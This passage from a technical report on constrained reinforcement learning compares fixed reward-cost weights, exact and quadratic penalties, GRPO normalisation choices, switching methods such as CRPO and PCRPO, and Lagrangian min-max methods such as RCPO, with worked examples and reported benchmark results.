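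These failures are consistent with the positive results because a ban on failure is a different kind of constraint from a non-zero risk limit. As Massiani and colleagues explain, a risk limit of zero removes the actions that lead out of the viability kernel. The remaining problem is an ordinary one with a single reward, fewer actions and a deterministic optimum. If the cost limit in the running example were 0, the answer would be x = 0, and every w above 1 would give it. With any non-zero risk limit, the optimum may require randomising, and a penalty alone may not produce it.

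A fixed weight can also work for an average limit if a deterministic policy meets the limit exactly. Suppose we add a third action, "medium", with a reward of 0.7 and a cost of 0.5. For any w between 0.6 and 1.4, "medium" has the highest weighted sum, and it is also the best policy under the limit of 0.5. But if the limit dropped to 0.4, the best policy would choose "medium" 80% of the time and "slow" otherwise, for a reward of 0.56. A deterministic policy would have to choose "slow", for a reward of 0. When an agent has many actions with gradually increasing costs, the gaps between deterministic policies are smaller and a weighted sum can get close to most limits. The designer still has to find the weight and repeat the search whenever the limit changes. A later section describes how Tessler and colleagues compared fixed weights with a learned one.

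Algorithms that reward randomness, such as SAC, also soften the jump. If the agent receives a bonus of 0.1 times the entropy of its policy, a standard measure of randomness, the optimum in the two-action example becomes

x = 1/(1 + e^(−(1 − w)/0.1))

A weight of 1 now gives a cost of exactly 0.5. A weight of 0.9 gives 0.73 and 1.1 gives 0.27, so a 10% error in w changes the cost by almost half.

### Penalising only the excess

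A penalty can take the limit into account if it applies only to the part of the average cost above the limit. The objective is then

J(π) − β max(0, J_c(π) − d)

In the running example, the objective is x − β max(0, x − 0.5). Its slope is 1 below the limit and 1 − β above it, so the unique optimum is x = 0.5 for any β above 1. Optimisation researchers call this an "exact penalty". It works because the objective is no longer linear in the occupancy measure, so its maximum can lie between corners.

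The max has to apply to the average cost. If it applied at each step, "fast" would have an excess of 0.5 and "slow" would have none, so the objective would be x − 0.5βx, which is again an ordinary weighted sum. An exact penalty therefore requires estimating the policy's average cost during training, while a fixed per-step reward does not.

The threshold for β is the size of the correct multiplier, which is 1 in this example but unknown to the designer in a real task. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) therefore increases the penalty coefficient during training. It also uses the linear penalty above only for small violations, squares the excess for large ones, and averages the two in between. The squared term brings a badly unsafe policy back faster, while the linear term makes a finite coefficient enough near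 the limit. An alternative, the logarithmic barrier, grows without bound as the policy approaches the limit from the safe side and is undefined for a policy that starts in violation.

Gao and colleagues report better reward and constraint satisfaction than their baselines. But their exactness theorem doesn't directly cover the version they run, because it assumes the sharp corner of the max. They replace the max with a smooth curve that keeps some slope even below the limit.

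A purely quadratic penalty is smooth and easier to analyse, but it always leaves a small violation when the limit restricts the reward. In the running example, the optimum of

x − β max(0, x − 0.5)²

is x = 0.5 + 1/(2β), or 0.55 for β = 10 and 0.505 for β = 100. The slope of the penalty at x is 2β(x − 0.5), and this acts as the weight on cost. At the optimum it is exactly 1, the correct multiplier. So although β is fixed, the weight on cost changes with the violation, and some violation has to remain to keep the weight up.

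*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) proves that this can work despite the remaining violation. The agent has no task reward and tries to visit states and actions as evenly as possible, subject to a constraint such as a cost limit. The paper proves that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, policy-gradient training with a suitably chosen fixed β reaches any desired accuracy in both the objective and the constraint. The guarantee applies to the final policy, while earlier guarantees for this problem covered only averages over training. It also requires only that some policy satisfies the constraint, even if none does so with slack. Higher accuracy requires a larger β, which makes the objective steeper, so training needs smaller steps.

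### What a weight means after normalisation

So far, w has had a fixed meaning: it is the amount of reward that cancels one unit of cost. Some training algorithms rescale their signals, and this changes what the weight means. An important case is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for fine-tuning language models. It has no critic. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers and computes the advantage of each one as

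(reward − group mean)/group standard deviation

The designer can add the reward and the cost and then normalise the sum, or normalise each one before adding them. Suppose four answers have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and costs of 0, 10, 0 and 10, and the weight on cost is 0.1.

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Advantage if summed first | Advantage if normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.1 |
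| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | −1.41 | −1.1 |

If we sum before normalising, the cost of answer 2 cancels its reward, and training neither encourages nor discourages it. If we normalise separately, a cost of 10 becomes one standard deviation above the mean, the weight reduces this to 0.1, and training strongly encourages answer 2. Summing first suits a designer who wants ten units of cost to cancel one unit of reward, while normalising separately suits one who wants cost to matter a tenth as much as reward.

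In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) argue for separate normalisation. They show that summing the reward and cost before normalising is equivalent to normalising them separately with a cost weight of λσ_C/σ_S instead of λ, where σ_C is the standard deviation of the cost in the group and σ_S is the standard deviation of the sum. In the table this weight is 0.1 × 5/0.71, or 0.71, and the reward's effective weight is also 0.71. They object to summing first because changing one multiplier changes σ_S, and therefore the effective weight of every other term.

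This objection is weaker than it sounds. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that dividing every term by the same σ_S changes the size of a group's update but preserves the terms' relative weights. The main difficulty is that signals on different scales need very different weights. In one example from that paper, a single reward accounts for 91% of the variation in the sum.

The denominator does affect the balance between prompts. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages on very easy and very hard prompts, where most answers score alike. Separate normalisation has a similar effect on constraints. Suppose a violation has a cost of 1 and a group has 16 answers. If eight violate the constraint, the normalised costs of safe and unsafe answers differ by 2. If only one does, they differ by 4.1. The same weight therefore penalises a violation about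 twice as heavily when violations are rare. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't preserve the original Lagrangian. If every answer in a group has the same cost, neither method pushes towards safety, even if all the answers break the limit.

Another argument for separate normalisation is that it keeps more information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers scored on two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer earns nothing, summing first gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both, while separate normalisation gives it twice the advantage for earning both. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that, after summing, training can't distinguish answers that reach the same total in different ways. But a weighted sum is meant to treat such answers as equal, so this is a loss only if the weights don't reflect what the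 designer wants. Separate normalisation is still a weighted sum, as *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) notes, and conflicting objectives can still pull the policy in opposite directions.

The experiments favour separate normalisation more clearly than the theory does. Girgis and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding lava, and tried fixed weights from 0 to 1 on the lava cost. When they summed before normalising, even a weight of 0.01 nearly eliminated visits to lava, so larger weights made little further difference. With separate normalisation, visits fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached the goal more often.

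They also fine-tuned a vision-language model to plan driving trajectories. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is zero for any scene with a serious violation, such as an at-fault collision or leaving the drivable area. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 0.651 on real scenes. Afterwards, it scored as follows:

| Weights | Summed first | Normalised separately |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and equal | 0.445 | 0.490 |
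| Fixed, chosen from the starting model's behaviour | 0.463 | 0.623 |
| Learned multipliers | 0.743 | 0.774 |

All four runs with fixed weights made the model worse, and both runs with learned multipliers improved it. Learning the weights helped more than changing the normalisation. In the best run, the multipliers first put more weight on staying on the road and later on avoiding collisions, a shift that fixed weights can't make. But Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of fixed weights, so a better set may exist.

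*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same approach to a robot arm that must complete tasks without touching obstacles. The policy trains inside a learned video model that predicts what the robot would see, and separate networks estimate task success and the risk of contact. *SafeDojo* argues that a fixed penalty makes the result depend on a hand-picked weight and does not enforce the limit. On the main simulated benchmark, SafeDojo completed 53% of tasks without a collision, against 45% for the best alternative. On a second set with different obstacle positions, the two were practically equal.

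The ablations, which cover a single task, give less support to the adaptive multiplier. Fixing the multiplier at its starting value of 0.3 lowered collision-free success only from 48% to 46% and raised overall task success from 60% to 68%. The starting value mattered much more. When the multiplier could adapt, collision-free success was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6.

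The update rule helps explain this. At the selected checkpoint, the predicted cost was about 0.1 below its limit. With a step size of 0.05, the multiplier changed by only about 0.005 per update, and training lasted 20 to 100 updates. In a run this short, a learned weight behaves much like a fixed one, so the designer still has to choose its starting value well.

A fixed weighted sum can fail however well the designer chooses the weights. Liu and colleagues found that if one objective is much easier than another, a language model may concentrate on the easy one even when the other has a much larger weight. They had more success when they counted the easier reward only if the answer's score on the harder objective reached a threshold.

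## How do alternating updates work, and what do they guarantee?

No fixed weight makes x = 0.5 the unique best choice in the running example. Alternating updates avoid having to search for a weight. The other algorithms in this section are modeled on CRPO, by Xu and colleagues.

### One round of CRPO

Each round starts with temporal-difference learning, which estimates the current policy's reward and cost values. For each cost, the algorithm averages the values over starting states and the policy's actions to estimate J_c(π), then compares it with d + ε, where ε is a small tolerance. If no estimate exceeds d + ε, the algorithm saves the policy in a list and takes one step to increase reward. Otherwise, it takes one step to reduce a cost whose estimate is too high. Either step can use any standard method, such as PPO or SAC.

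In the running example, suppose x starts at 0.24, each step changes it by 0.1, and the tolerance is 0.05. Reward steps raise x to 0.34, 0.44 and 0.54. The last value is over the limit of 0.5 but under 0.55, so it passes, and another reward step takes x to 0.64. That fails, a cost step brings x back to 0.54, and from then on x alternates between 0.54 and 0.64. Smaller steps make the swing narrower but don't end it. (The natural policy gradient, the kind of step that Xu and colleagues analyse, would change the log-odds of "fast" by a fixed amount instead of x itself, but x would chatter in the same way.)

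After 100 rounds, the current policy is x = 0.64, which exceeds the cost limit by 28%. The list holds 52 policies: 0.24, 0.34, 0.44 and 49 copies of 0.54. CRPO returns one of these at random. The returned policy has a 94% chance of being 0.54, and its average value is 0.53.

### What the guarantee covers

For problems with finitely many states and actions, Xu and colleagues prove that after T rounds, with high probability, the expected reward over that random draw is within O(1/√T) of the best feasible policy's, and the expected cost exceeds the limit by at most O(1/√T). The constants grow with the number of states and actions and as γ approaches 1.

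The proof tracks D, a measure of how far the current policy is from the best feasible one. Leaving out factors of 1 − γ and errors in the value estimates, a step of size α has one of two effects, each up to an error of Cα²:

- A reward step lowers D by at least α times the reward gap, the amount by which the current policy earns less than the best feasible one.
- A cost step lowers D by at least αε, because the current policy's cost is over the limit by more than ε and the best feasible policy's is not.

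D starts at some value D₀ and can't go below zero. If N of the T rounds are cost steps, then

α · (sum of reward gaps) + αεN ≤ D₀ + CTα²

where the sum runs over the policies in the list. With α = 1/√T, this becomes

(sum of reward gaps) + εN ≤ (D₀ + C)√T

Let ε = 2(D₀ + C)/√T. If more than half the rounds are cost steps, εN alone exceeds the right-hand side, so the sum of gaps must be negative. The listed policies then earn more on average than the best feasible policy, which is possible because the tolerance lets them exceed the cost limit. Otherwise, the list contains policies from at least half the rounds, and their average gap is at most 2(D₀ + C)/√T.

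The cost guarantee is stronger than the reward guarantee. Every policy in the list passed the check, so each violates the constraint by at most ε plus the error in its cost estimate. The reward bound holds only on average, and the draw could return an early policy such as x = 0.24. Neither bound covers the last iterate, the policy most people would deploy.

Halving the error also takes four times as many rounds, and each round needs a number of value updates roughly proportional to T, so the total rises 16-fold. A second theorem covers two-layer neural networks. Its guarantee includes an additional error that shrinks as m^(−1/8), where m is the network's width, so halving this error takes a network 256 times as wide. The theorem also assumes that very wide networks of this type can represent the true value functions.

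For the neural-network setting, Xu and colleagues compare their result with Ding and colleagues' 2020 result for a min-max method. The reward rates are the same, but the min-max method's violation bound is O(1/T^(1/4)). Ignoring constants, the bound after 10,000 rounds is 0.01 for CRPO and 0.1 for the min-max method. Both are upper bounds, so the comparison is between what had been proved by then, and the min-max method may do better than its bound in practice.

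Xu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of method on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and Acrobot, where it swings up a two-link arm. Each task had two costs, and each method ran with ten seeds. CRPO used a tolerance of 0.5. The min-max method's multipliers started at zero and used the best step size the researchers found. CRPO got the costs under their limits sooner, then kept them almost exactly at the limits and earned more reward. The min-max method's final policies also satisfied the constraints, but its costs swung above and below the limits during training. Xu and colleagues explain that CRPO returns to improving reward as soon as the costs are within tolerance, whereas a multiplier takes time to fall. They report that CRPO worked about equally well over a wide range of tolerances. These learning curves from two small tasks support the explanation, but they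 don't show how large the advantage would be on other tasks.

### When successive steps undo each other

In the running example, a reward step followed by a cost step leaves x where it was. Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this is a general weakness of CRPO, and propose a variant called PCRPO.

Let g_r be the gradient of reward, which is the direction of parameter change that raises reward fastest, and let g_c be the direction that lowers cost fastest. If the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, they conflict, and a small step along either one makes the other objective worse. PCRPO removes from each direction the part that opposes the other:

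g_r⁺ = g_r − (g_r·g_c/‖g_c‖²) g_c

g_c⁺ = g_c − (g_c·g_r/‖g_r‖²) g_r

It then steps along the average of g_r⁺ and g_c⁺. If the angle is 90 degrees or less, it uses the plain average of g_r and g_c.

For example, let g_r = (1, 0) and g_c = (−2, 3.46). Their lengths are 1 and 4, and the angle between them is 120 degrees. The table gives each objective's rate of change for a small step.

| Step | Direction | Change in reward | Reduction in cost | Length |
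|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−0.5, 1.73) | −0.5 | 7 | 1.80 |
| Projected average | (0.375, 1.95) | +0.375 | 6 | 1.98 |

The plain average lowers reward because the cost direction is four times as long as the reward direction and outweighs it. The projected average improves both objectives. In general, it improves each objective at a rate of half that objective's squared gradient length times sin²θ, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. This rate is positive for any conflict short of 180 degrees.

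Gu and colleagues justify projection differently, arguing that the projected average is better because it is always at least as long as the plain one when the gradients conflict. That is true in the table, but if the angle between the gradients widens to 150 degrees, the projected average has length 1.22 and the plain one 1.59. They correctly show that projection increases the coefficients of both g_r and g_c, but they overlook that the two vectors partly cancel. Length is also the wrong test, because at 150 degrees the shorter, projected step improves both objectives, while the longer, plain step lowers reward.

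Projecting only one of the gradients can still increase cost. If the lengths are swapped, so that the reward direction has length 4 and the cost direction has length 1, averaging the original g_r with g_c⁺ increases cost at a rate of 0.625. Gu and colleagues tested a one-sided variant on a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, and PCRPO did better than the variant on both reward and cost.

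The projected average is a weighted sum of g_r and g_c. In the 120-degree example, the weights are 1.5 and 0.56. PCRPO therefore weighs reward against cost, but it calculates new weights from the gradients at every step.

### A soft band around the limit

PCRPO combines the reward and cost gradients only when the estimated cost is within a band around the limit. Above the band, it uses only the cost gradient, and below the band, only the reward gradient. The band is meant to replace the abrupt switch that makes CRPO oscillate around the limit.

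In the running example, the two directions are exactly opposite, so the projected average is zero. With a band from 0.45 to 0.55, x rises from 0.24 to 0.54 and stays there. This stops the chatter, but x stays wherever it enters the band. If it had entered at 0.46, it would have stayed there and given up some reward that the limit allows.

The same can happen in larger problems. If no small change to the policy improves both objectives, g_r and g_c point in opposite directions and the projected step is zero. A fixed band can therefore leave the cost anywhere within the band. In one of Gu and colleagues' experiments, a simulated walker had a cost limit of 40 and a band extending 20 either side. The cost settled at the band's boundary when the band was fixed, and at the limit when the band shrank towards zero during training.

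Their convergence theorem doesn't resolve this. It shows that, with small enough steps, J(π) − J_c(π) keeps rising while the angle is below 180 degrees. This difference is a weighted sum with a weight of 1, and it doesn't include the limit d. In the running example, it equals zero for every x.

To test PCRPO, Gu and colleagues built Safety-MuJoCo, a benchmark of eight simulated robot tasks. Most of its costs penalise large actions, and some also penalise an unhealthy posture such as a fall. They report that PCRPO beat CRPO on both reward and cost in the walking and standing-up tasks. In two speed-limited tasks from another library, Omnisafe, PCRPO met the cost limit on both, while two established methods, CUP and PPO-Lagrangian, did not. The paper reports these results as curves. On the walking and standing-up tasks, training ignored safety for the first 640,000 steps to encourage exploration,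 so those results describe the later policies, not harm early in training.

PCRPO has no multiplier to tune, but it does have a band to set, and the settings varied a lot between tasks. The band extended 5 either side of a limit of 40 for the walker, 300 either side of 1,200 for the standing-up task, and 0.25 either side of 0.5 for a four-legged "ant". For a hopping robot, it extended only below the limit.

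### Collecting more data when the gradients conflict

*Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) presents ESPO, which keeps PCRPO's band and changes how much data each update uses. If the gradients conflict inside the band, the next batch is the usual size or somewhat larger. Otherwise, it is 30% to 50% smaller than usual.

More data is useful during a conflict because projection can magnify errors in the gradients. In the 120-degree example, projection triples the weight on the reward gradient, from 0.5 to 1.5, which also triples the effect of any error in that gradient. The paper's proof that ESPO needs fewer samples assumes that estimation error falls linearly with batch size. Sampling error usually falls with the square root of the batch size, in which case the best allocation would still give a gradient with triple the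 weight about twice as many samples.

ESPO used 5.1 to 6.2 million samples on three Safety-MuJoCo tasks, compared with 8 million for CRPO and PCRPO. On two Omnisafe tasks it used 7.3 and 7.6 million, compared with 10 million for three other baselines. Gu and colleagues report that ESPO's reward was at least comparable to that of CRPO and PCRPO, and that it met the cost limits. In the main experiments on the walking and standing-up tasks, ESPO never used larger batches than usual, so it needed fewer samples only because it used smaller ones. When the researchers allowed 20% larger batches on the walking task, reward improved and training took 67 minutes instead of 58, still less than CRPO's 71.

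They also counted the updates on the standing-up task:

| Method | Reward only | Both | Cost only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPO | 178 | – | 322 |
| ESPO | 298 | 199 | 3 |

CRPO used almost two-thirds of its updates to reduce cost alone. The cost limit was 1,400, but ESPO's band extended 300 above it, so ESPO took a cost-only step only when the cost exceeded 1,700. Some of the difference between the two methods therefore comes from ESPO's looser definition of a violation.

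Gu and colleagues also prove that ESPO can stay inside or below the band once it gets there, and they conclude that from then on it always optimizes reward at least partly. The proof doesn't support that conclusion, because it relies on allowing steps inside the band to put all their weight on reducing cost. Such a step is the same as CRPO's cost step.

Their main theorem, which they say also covers PCRPO, gives ESPO the same O(1/√T) rates as CRPO. However, the proof has a gap because it assumes that the two weights in a projected step add up to at most 2. In the 120-degree example they add up to 2.06, and the sum grows without limit as one gradient becomes much longer than the other. The proof needs a further condition that keeps the lengths comparable. As with CRPO, the theorem applies to a policy drawn at random from those seen in training, but the practical algorithm returns the last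 one.

### Several rewards at once

*Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) introduces CR-MOPO for tasks with more than one reward, such as moving quickly and keeping the torso high. When a constraint is violated, CR-MOPO takes a step that only reduces cost, as CRPO does. When the constraints hold, it looks for a direction that maximizes the smallest weighted improvement while staying close to the weighted average of the reward gradients. This prevents a single large gradient from dominating the step.

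CR-MOPO also has O(1/√T) guarantees, but the one for reward is fairly weak. It limits how far the returned policy falls short of an optimal one only under the reward weighting most favourable to the returned policy, which may not be the weighting the designer wanted.

Gu and colleagues point out that methods calculating their weights from gradients can fail to reach an optimal trade-off. Gradients are noisy in practice, and the same noise affects both the weights and the gradients they multiply, so the errors are correlated and do not average out. The remedies are very accurate value estimates or averaging the weights over time. PCRPO's projection has the same weakness, and its paper relies on accurate estimates.

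The experiments compare CR-MOPO with LP3, a min-max method for several rewards. On a walking task, CR-MOPO earned over 800 for movement and over 600 for height, while LP3 earned over 250 and about 800, so the result is more a different trade-off than a clear improvement. On a humanoid task, both methods earned about 400 on one reward, and CR-MOPO earned 600 on the other, compared with 300 for LP3.

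Another version, CR-MOPO-S, treats low cost as one of the objectives even when the constraint holds, to keep the policy well inside the limit. A policy at the edge can easily cross the limit and start to oscillate. On a running task, both versions did better than CRPO on reward and cost. CR-MOPO-S works best if the objectives are partly compatible. In this report's running example they are completely opposed, so lowering cost further inside the limit could only reduce reward.

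### When the cost estimate is wrong

All these algorithms choose the type of step by comparing an estimated cost with a threshold, so a small error near the threshold can reverse the decision. Suppose that CRPO, in the running example, estimates the cost of x = 0.54 from 100 sampled actions. The true cost is within the tolerance, but the estimate exceeds 0.55 about 38% of the time, and the algorithm then takes a cost step instead of a reward step. At x = 0.64, the true cost is too high, but the estimate falls within the threshold about 4% of the time. When this happens, the algorithm raises x to 0.74 and adds the unsafe policy to the list from which it draws its output. With 10,000 samples, the error at x = 0.54 happens only about 2% of the time.

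A wider tolerance only moves the threshold, so it doesn't remove these mistakes. A multiplier changes a little with each estimate, which averages out some of the noise, whereas CRPO bases each whole step on a single estimate.

Bias is worse than noise because later rounds don't correct it. If the cost critic always estimates 0.1 too low, policies with a true cost of up to 0.65 pass every time. A constant error in the reward critic matters less, because adding the same amount to every reward estimate doesn't change the ranking of actions, which determines the policy step. The cost critic's estimates must also be accurate in absolute terms, because the algorithm compares them with a fixed limit.

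This matters most in offline training, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try out its policy to measure the cost. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adapts both CRPO's switch and PCRPO's band to this setting. Its method, DRCORL, trains a diffusion model to imitate the behaviour in the data, then penalises the policy for straying from that behaviour.

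Guo and colleagues explain why offline cost estimates tend to be too low. An algorithm that selects low-cost actions will favour those whose cost it happens to underestimate. If two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, the lower of the two estimates averages 8.9. Bootstrapping can then pass the error on to earlier states. DRCORL therefore trains several cost critics and compares the limit with their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. If the mean is 9, the standard deviation is 2 and the multiple is 1, the algorithm uses 11, so a limit of 10 triggers a cost step. Because of this added margin, the algorithm also rejects some safe policies.

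DRCORL was the only one of seven methods to stay within the cost limit on all four simulated robots tested, with costs from 0% to 89% of the limit. It didn't always earn the most reward among the safe policies. On the walker it scored 0.74, while two Lagrangian baselines scored 0.80 and 0.76 and also stayed within the limit. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the switch from that of the diffusion model or the cautious cost estimate.

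## How do multi-timescale min-max methods work?

Min-max methods replace CRPO's switch with a multiplier λ, which they update slowly so that the critic and the actor can adjust to each new value.

### The two updates

Both updates follow the gradient of the Lagrangian from the first section:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The policy moves up this gradient, in the direction ∇J − λ∇J_c. At λ = 2, the actor will give up to two units of reward to avoid one unit of cost. The multiplier moves down the gradient. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_c(π) − d), so a descent step of size η adds η times the excess cost to λ, which is the rule given earlier. λ must stay nonnegative because a negative multiplier would reward the agent for causing harm.

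In the running example, the slope of L in x is 1 − λ. Suppose the actor learns fast enough to find the best x for each λ. If λ starts at 0 and η = 0.3, the actor chooses x = 1, the excess cost is 0.5, and each update raises λ by 0.15. After seven updates λ is 1.05 and the actor jumps to x = 0. This lowers λ to 0.90, the actor jumps back to x = 1, and the cycle repeats. In the long run the agent chooses "fast" half the time, which is the correct average, but its policy alternates between x = 0 and x = 1 and never settles at x = 0.5.

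### What a zero duality gap guarantees

For each λ, let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach. g(λ) is never less than the best feasible reward, because the best feasible policy has no excess cost and so incurs no penalty. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes this upper bound. If the lowest bound is above the best feasible reward, the difference is called the duality gap.

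*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that CMDPs have no duality gap if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare. This holds even though expected reward is not a concave function of the policy. The proof uses the way the best achievable reward changes with the cost limit. Given the best policies for two different limits, some third policy has an occupancy measure halfway between theirs, so it earns the average of their rewards at the average of their costs. The best reward at the middle limit is therefore at least the average of the other two, so the curve of reward against limit is concave. A concave curve lies on or below a straight line that touches it at d, and the slope of that line is the optimal multiplier, λ*.

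In the running example, g(λ) is 1 − 0.5λ for λ below 1 and 0.5λ above. Its minimum, at λ* = 1, is 0.5, which is also the best feasible reward.

With a neural network as the policy, a small gap can reappear. It grows in proportion to ε, which measures how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy. The paper's bound divides ε by 1 − γ once, but its own lemma implies that the bound for total discounted reward should divide by it twice. With γ = 0.99, the gap could therefore be 100 times larger than the paper's bound. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most policy networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. Such a network cannot, for example, choose a hard left or a hard right turn with equal probability, although the best policy under a cost limit may need such a mixture.

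They also analyse an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy for the current λ before each multiplier update, and show that g(λ) gets close to the best feasible reward. In a small navigation task, where the agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge 99% of the time, the gap vanished when they solved for the best path exactly, but shrank more slowly when they took only one policy-gradient step per multiplier update.

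These results are about the value of the problem and do not ensure that training produces a good policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by the same four researchers, makes this point. Every optimal policy maximises L at λ*, but other policies may maximise it too, as every x does in the running example.

One example has three locations. From the base, an agent can go to site 1 or site 2, and from either site it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The best policy chooses between the two available options with equal probability at every location. If the multipliers, which weight time at each site, are both below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, so it cannot spend a third at each site. If one multiplier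 is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays at that site forever. If both equal 1, every policy is equally good.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that, in general, one can't stop primal-dual training at some update and claim that the current policy is close to optimal. They guarantee that if the agent always acts on a best policy for the current λ, and λ keeps changing by the usual rule, the long-run averages satisfy the constraints with probability 1. Average reward is then within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B is the largest possible difference between a single step's cost and its limit. For the running example with η = 0.3, this bound is 0.0375.

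Saving all the policies and picking among them at random, as CRPO does, would turn this into a usable agent, but storing thousands of networks is impractical. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead give the multiplier λ to the policy as an extra input, train the policy for many values of λ, and keep updating λ after deployment. λ then records how far behind the agent is on each requirement. In a test where the agent had to monitor four regions, each for between 5% and 20% of the time, all 100 runs met every requirement.

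An ordinary primal-dual method also met the requirements on average in the three-location problem, but only while training continued. After a multiplier crossed 1, the policy took about 8,000 more rollouts to switch, because it had to relearn the other behaviour. The multiplier kept rising in the meantime, which made the temporary violations larger.

### Three speeds in Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

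Finding the best policy for every value of the multiplier λ would take too long in most deep learning problems. Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), by Tessler and colleagues, instead updates the critic, actor and λ together, with the critic fastest and λ slowest. The critic and actor learn from the penalised reward r − λc, and λ changes at the end of each episode.

Let η₁, η₂ and η₃ be the step sizes of the multiplier, actor and critic. The convergence proof requires each of them to shrink during training so that

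Σ η = ∞ and Σ η² < ∞

and it requires η₁/η₂ and η₂/η₃ to approach zero. The infinite sum lets each quantity travel as far as it needs to, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise die out. The vanishing ratios mean that the actor eventually sees a multiplier that is standing still, while the multiplier sees an actor that has already settled. Step sizes of 1/k, 1/k^0.8 and 1/k^0.6 at update k would satisfy all these conditions.

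When the constraint is on average torque, the actor and critic train on discounted torque, which Tessler and colleagues call a "guiding" penalty, while λ is updated using the actual average. To connect the two quantities, the proof assumes that every local minimum of the discounted penalty satisfies the constraint on average torque.

The feasibility guarantee depends on this assumption. As long as the policy violates the constraint, λ keeps rising, until the reward hardly matters and the actor is in effect minimising only the discounted penalty. It ends at a local minimum of that penalty, which is feasible by assumption. The assumption is plausible for torque, because a robot can always reduce its torque towards zero. It's less plausible if the cost measures time spent on the floor. A fallen robot may need a long, coordinated movement to get up, so small changes to its policy might not reduce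 the cost at all. Tessler and colleagues say that without such assumptions, training may stop at a policy that violates the constraint.

Even when the assumption holds, the theorem guarantees only a feasible policy, which may earn little reward. The proof also assumes that the actor converges to a definite point for each λ. In the running example, that point jumps from x = 1 to x = 0 as λ passes 1, which is one source of the oscillations discussed in the next section.

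### Fixed and learned weights on six robots

Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO with fixed weights on six simulated robots under the 25% torque limit, using PPO and a million steps of training. Each cell gives the final torque and reward:

| Robot | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
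| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

No single weight worked for all six robots. With a weight of 0.1, four stayed within the limit, but Swimmer and Humanoid exceeded it. Among the four, HalfCheetah's reward collapsed, while Ant lost less than a quarter of its reward. With a weight of 0.00001, all six robots exceeded the limit.

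The learned weight kept torque well below the limit on Ant and at or near it on five other robots, slightly exceeding it on Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah. Its clearest success was on Swimmer, where it earned six times as much reward as the only fixed weight that met the limit. On Humanoid, only the learned weight met the limit.

RCPO did badly on Walker2d, where it earned 592 and ended slightly over the torque limit. Training without any penalty met the limit and earned 3,364. RCPO starts with λ at zero, so torque presumably exceeded the limit at some point in training, and the resulting penalty pushed the policy towards a poor gait that it never left.

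The experiment also included no fixed weights between 0.00001 and 0.1 or between 0.1 and 100, and a weight somewhat below 0.1 might have worked well on HalfCheetah. The results show that a designer can't tune a weight on one robot and reuse it on another, but they don't show that a learned weight beats one tuned for each robot.

RCPO's critic also seems to help. In a grid task where a rover must avoid rocks, Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO with a version of the Lagrangian method that used complete sampled episodes instead of a critic. RCPO learned faster, and its results varied less.

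### A multiplier for every state

A single λ gives cost the same weight in every state. If the limit has to hold from every state, this weight can be too high in open space and too low beside a hazard. The constrained problem then needs a separate multiplier λ(s) for each state, which requires training a network to output λ(s) when states are continuous.

The obvious way to train the network is gradient ascent, which raises λ(s) wherever the expected future cost is too high. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this makes training unstable. Because the network generalises, raising λ near an obstacle also raises it in nearby safe states. Once the policy has learned to avoid a hazard, later updates can also erase the penalty there, even though the hazard remains.

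Their method, ALaM, makes two changes. It adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian, so that the policy feels a violation immediately instead of waiting for λ to rise. It also computes the value that each multiplier should have after the update, and trains the network to match it by ordinary regression. If F(s) is the excess cost from state s, and ρ is the strength of the quadratic penalty, the target is

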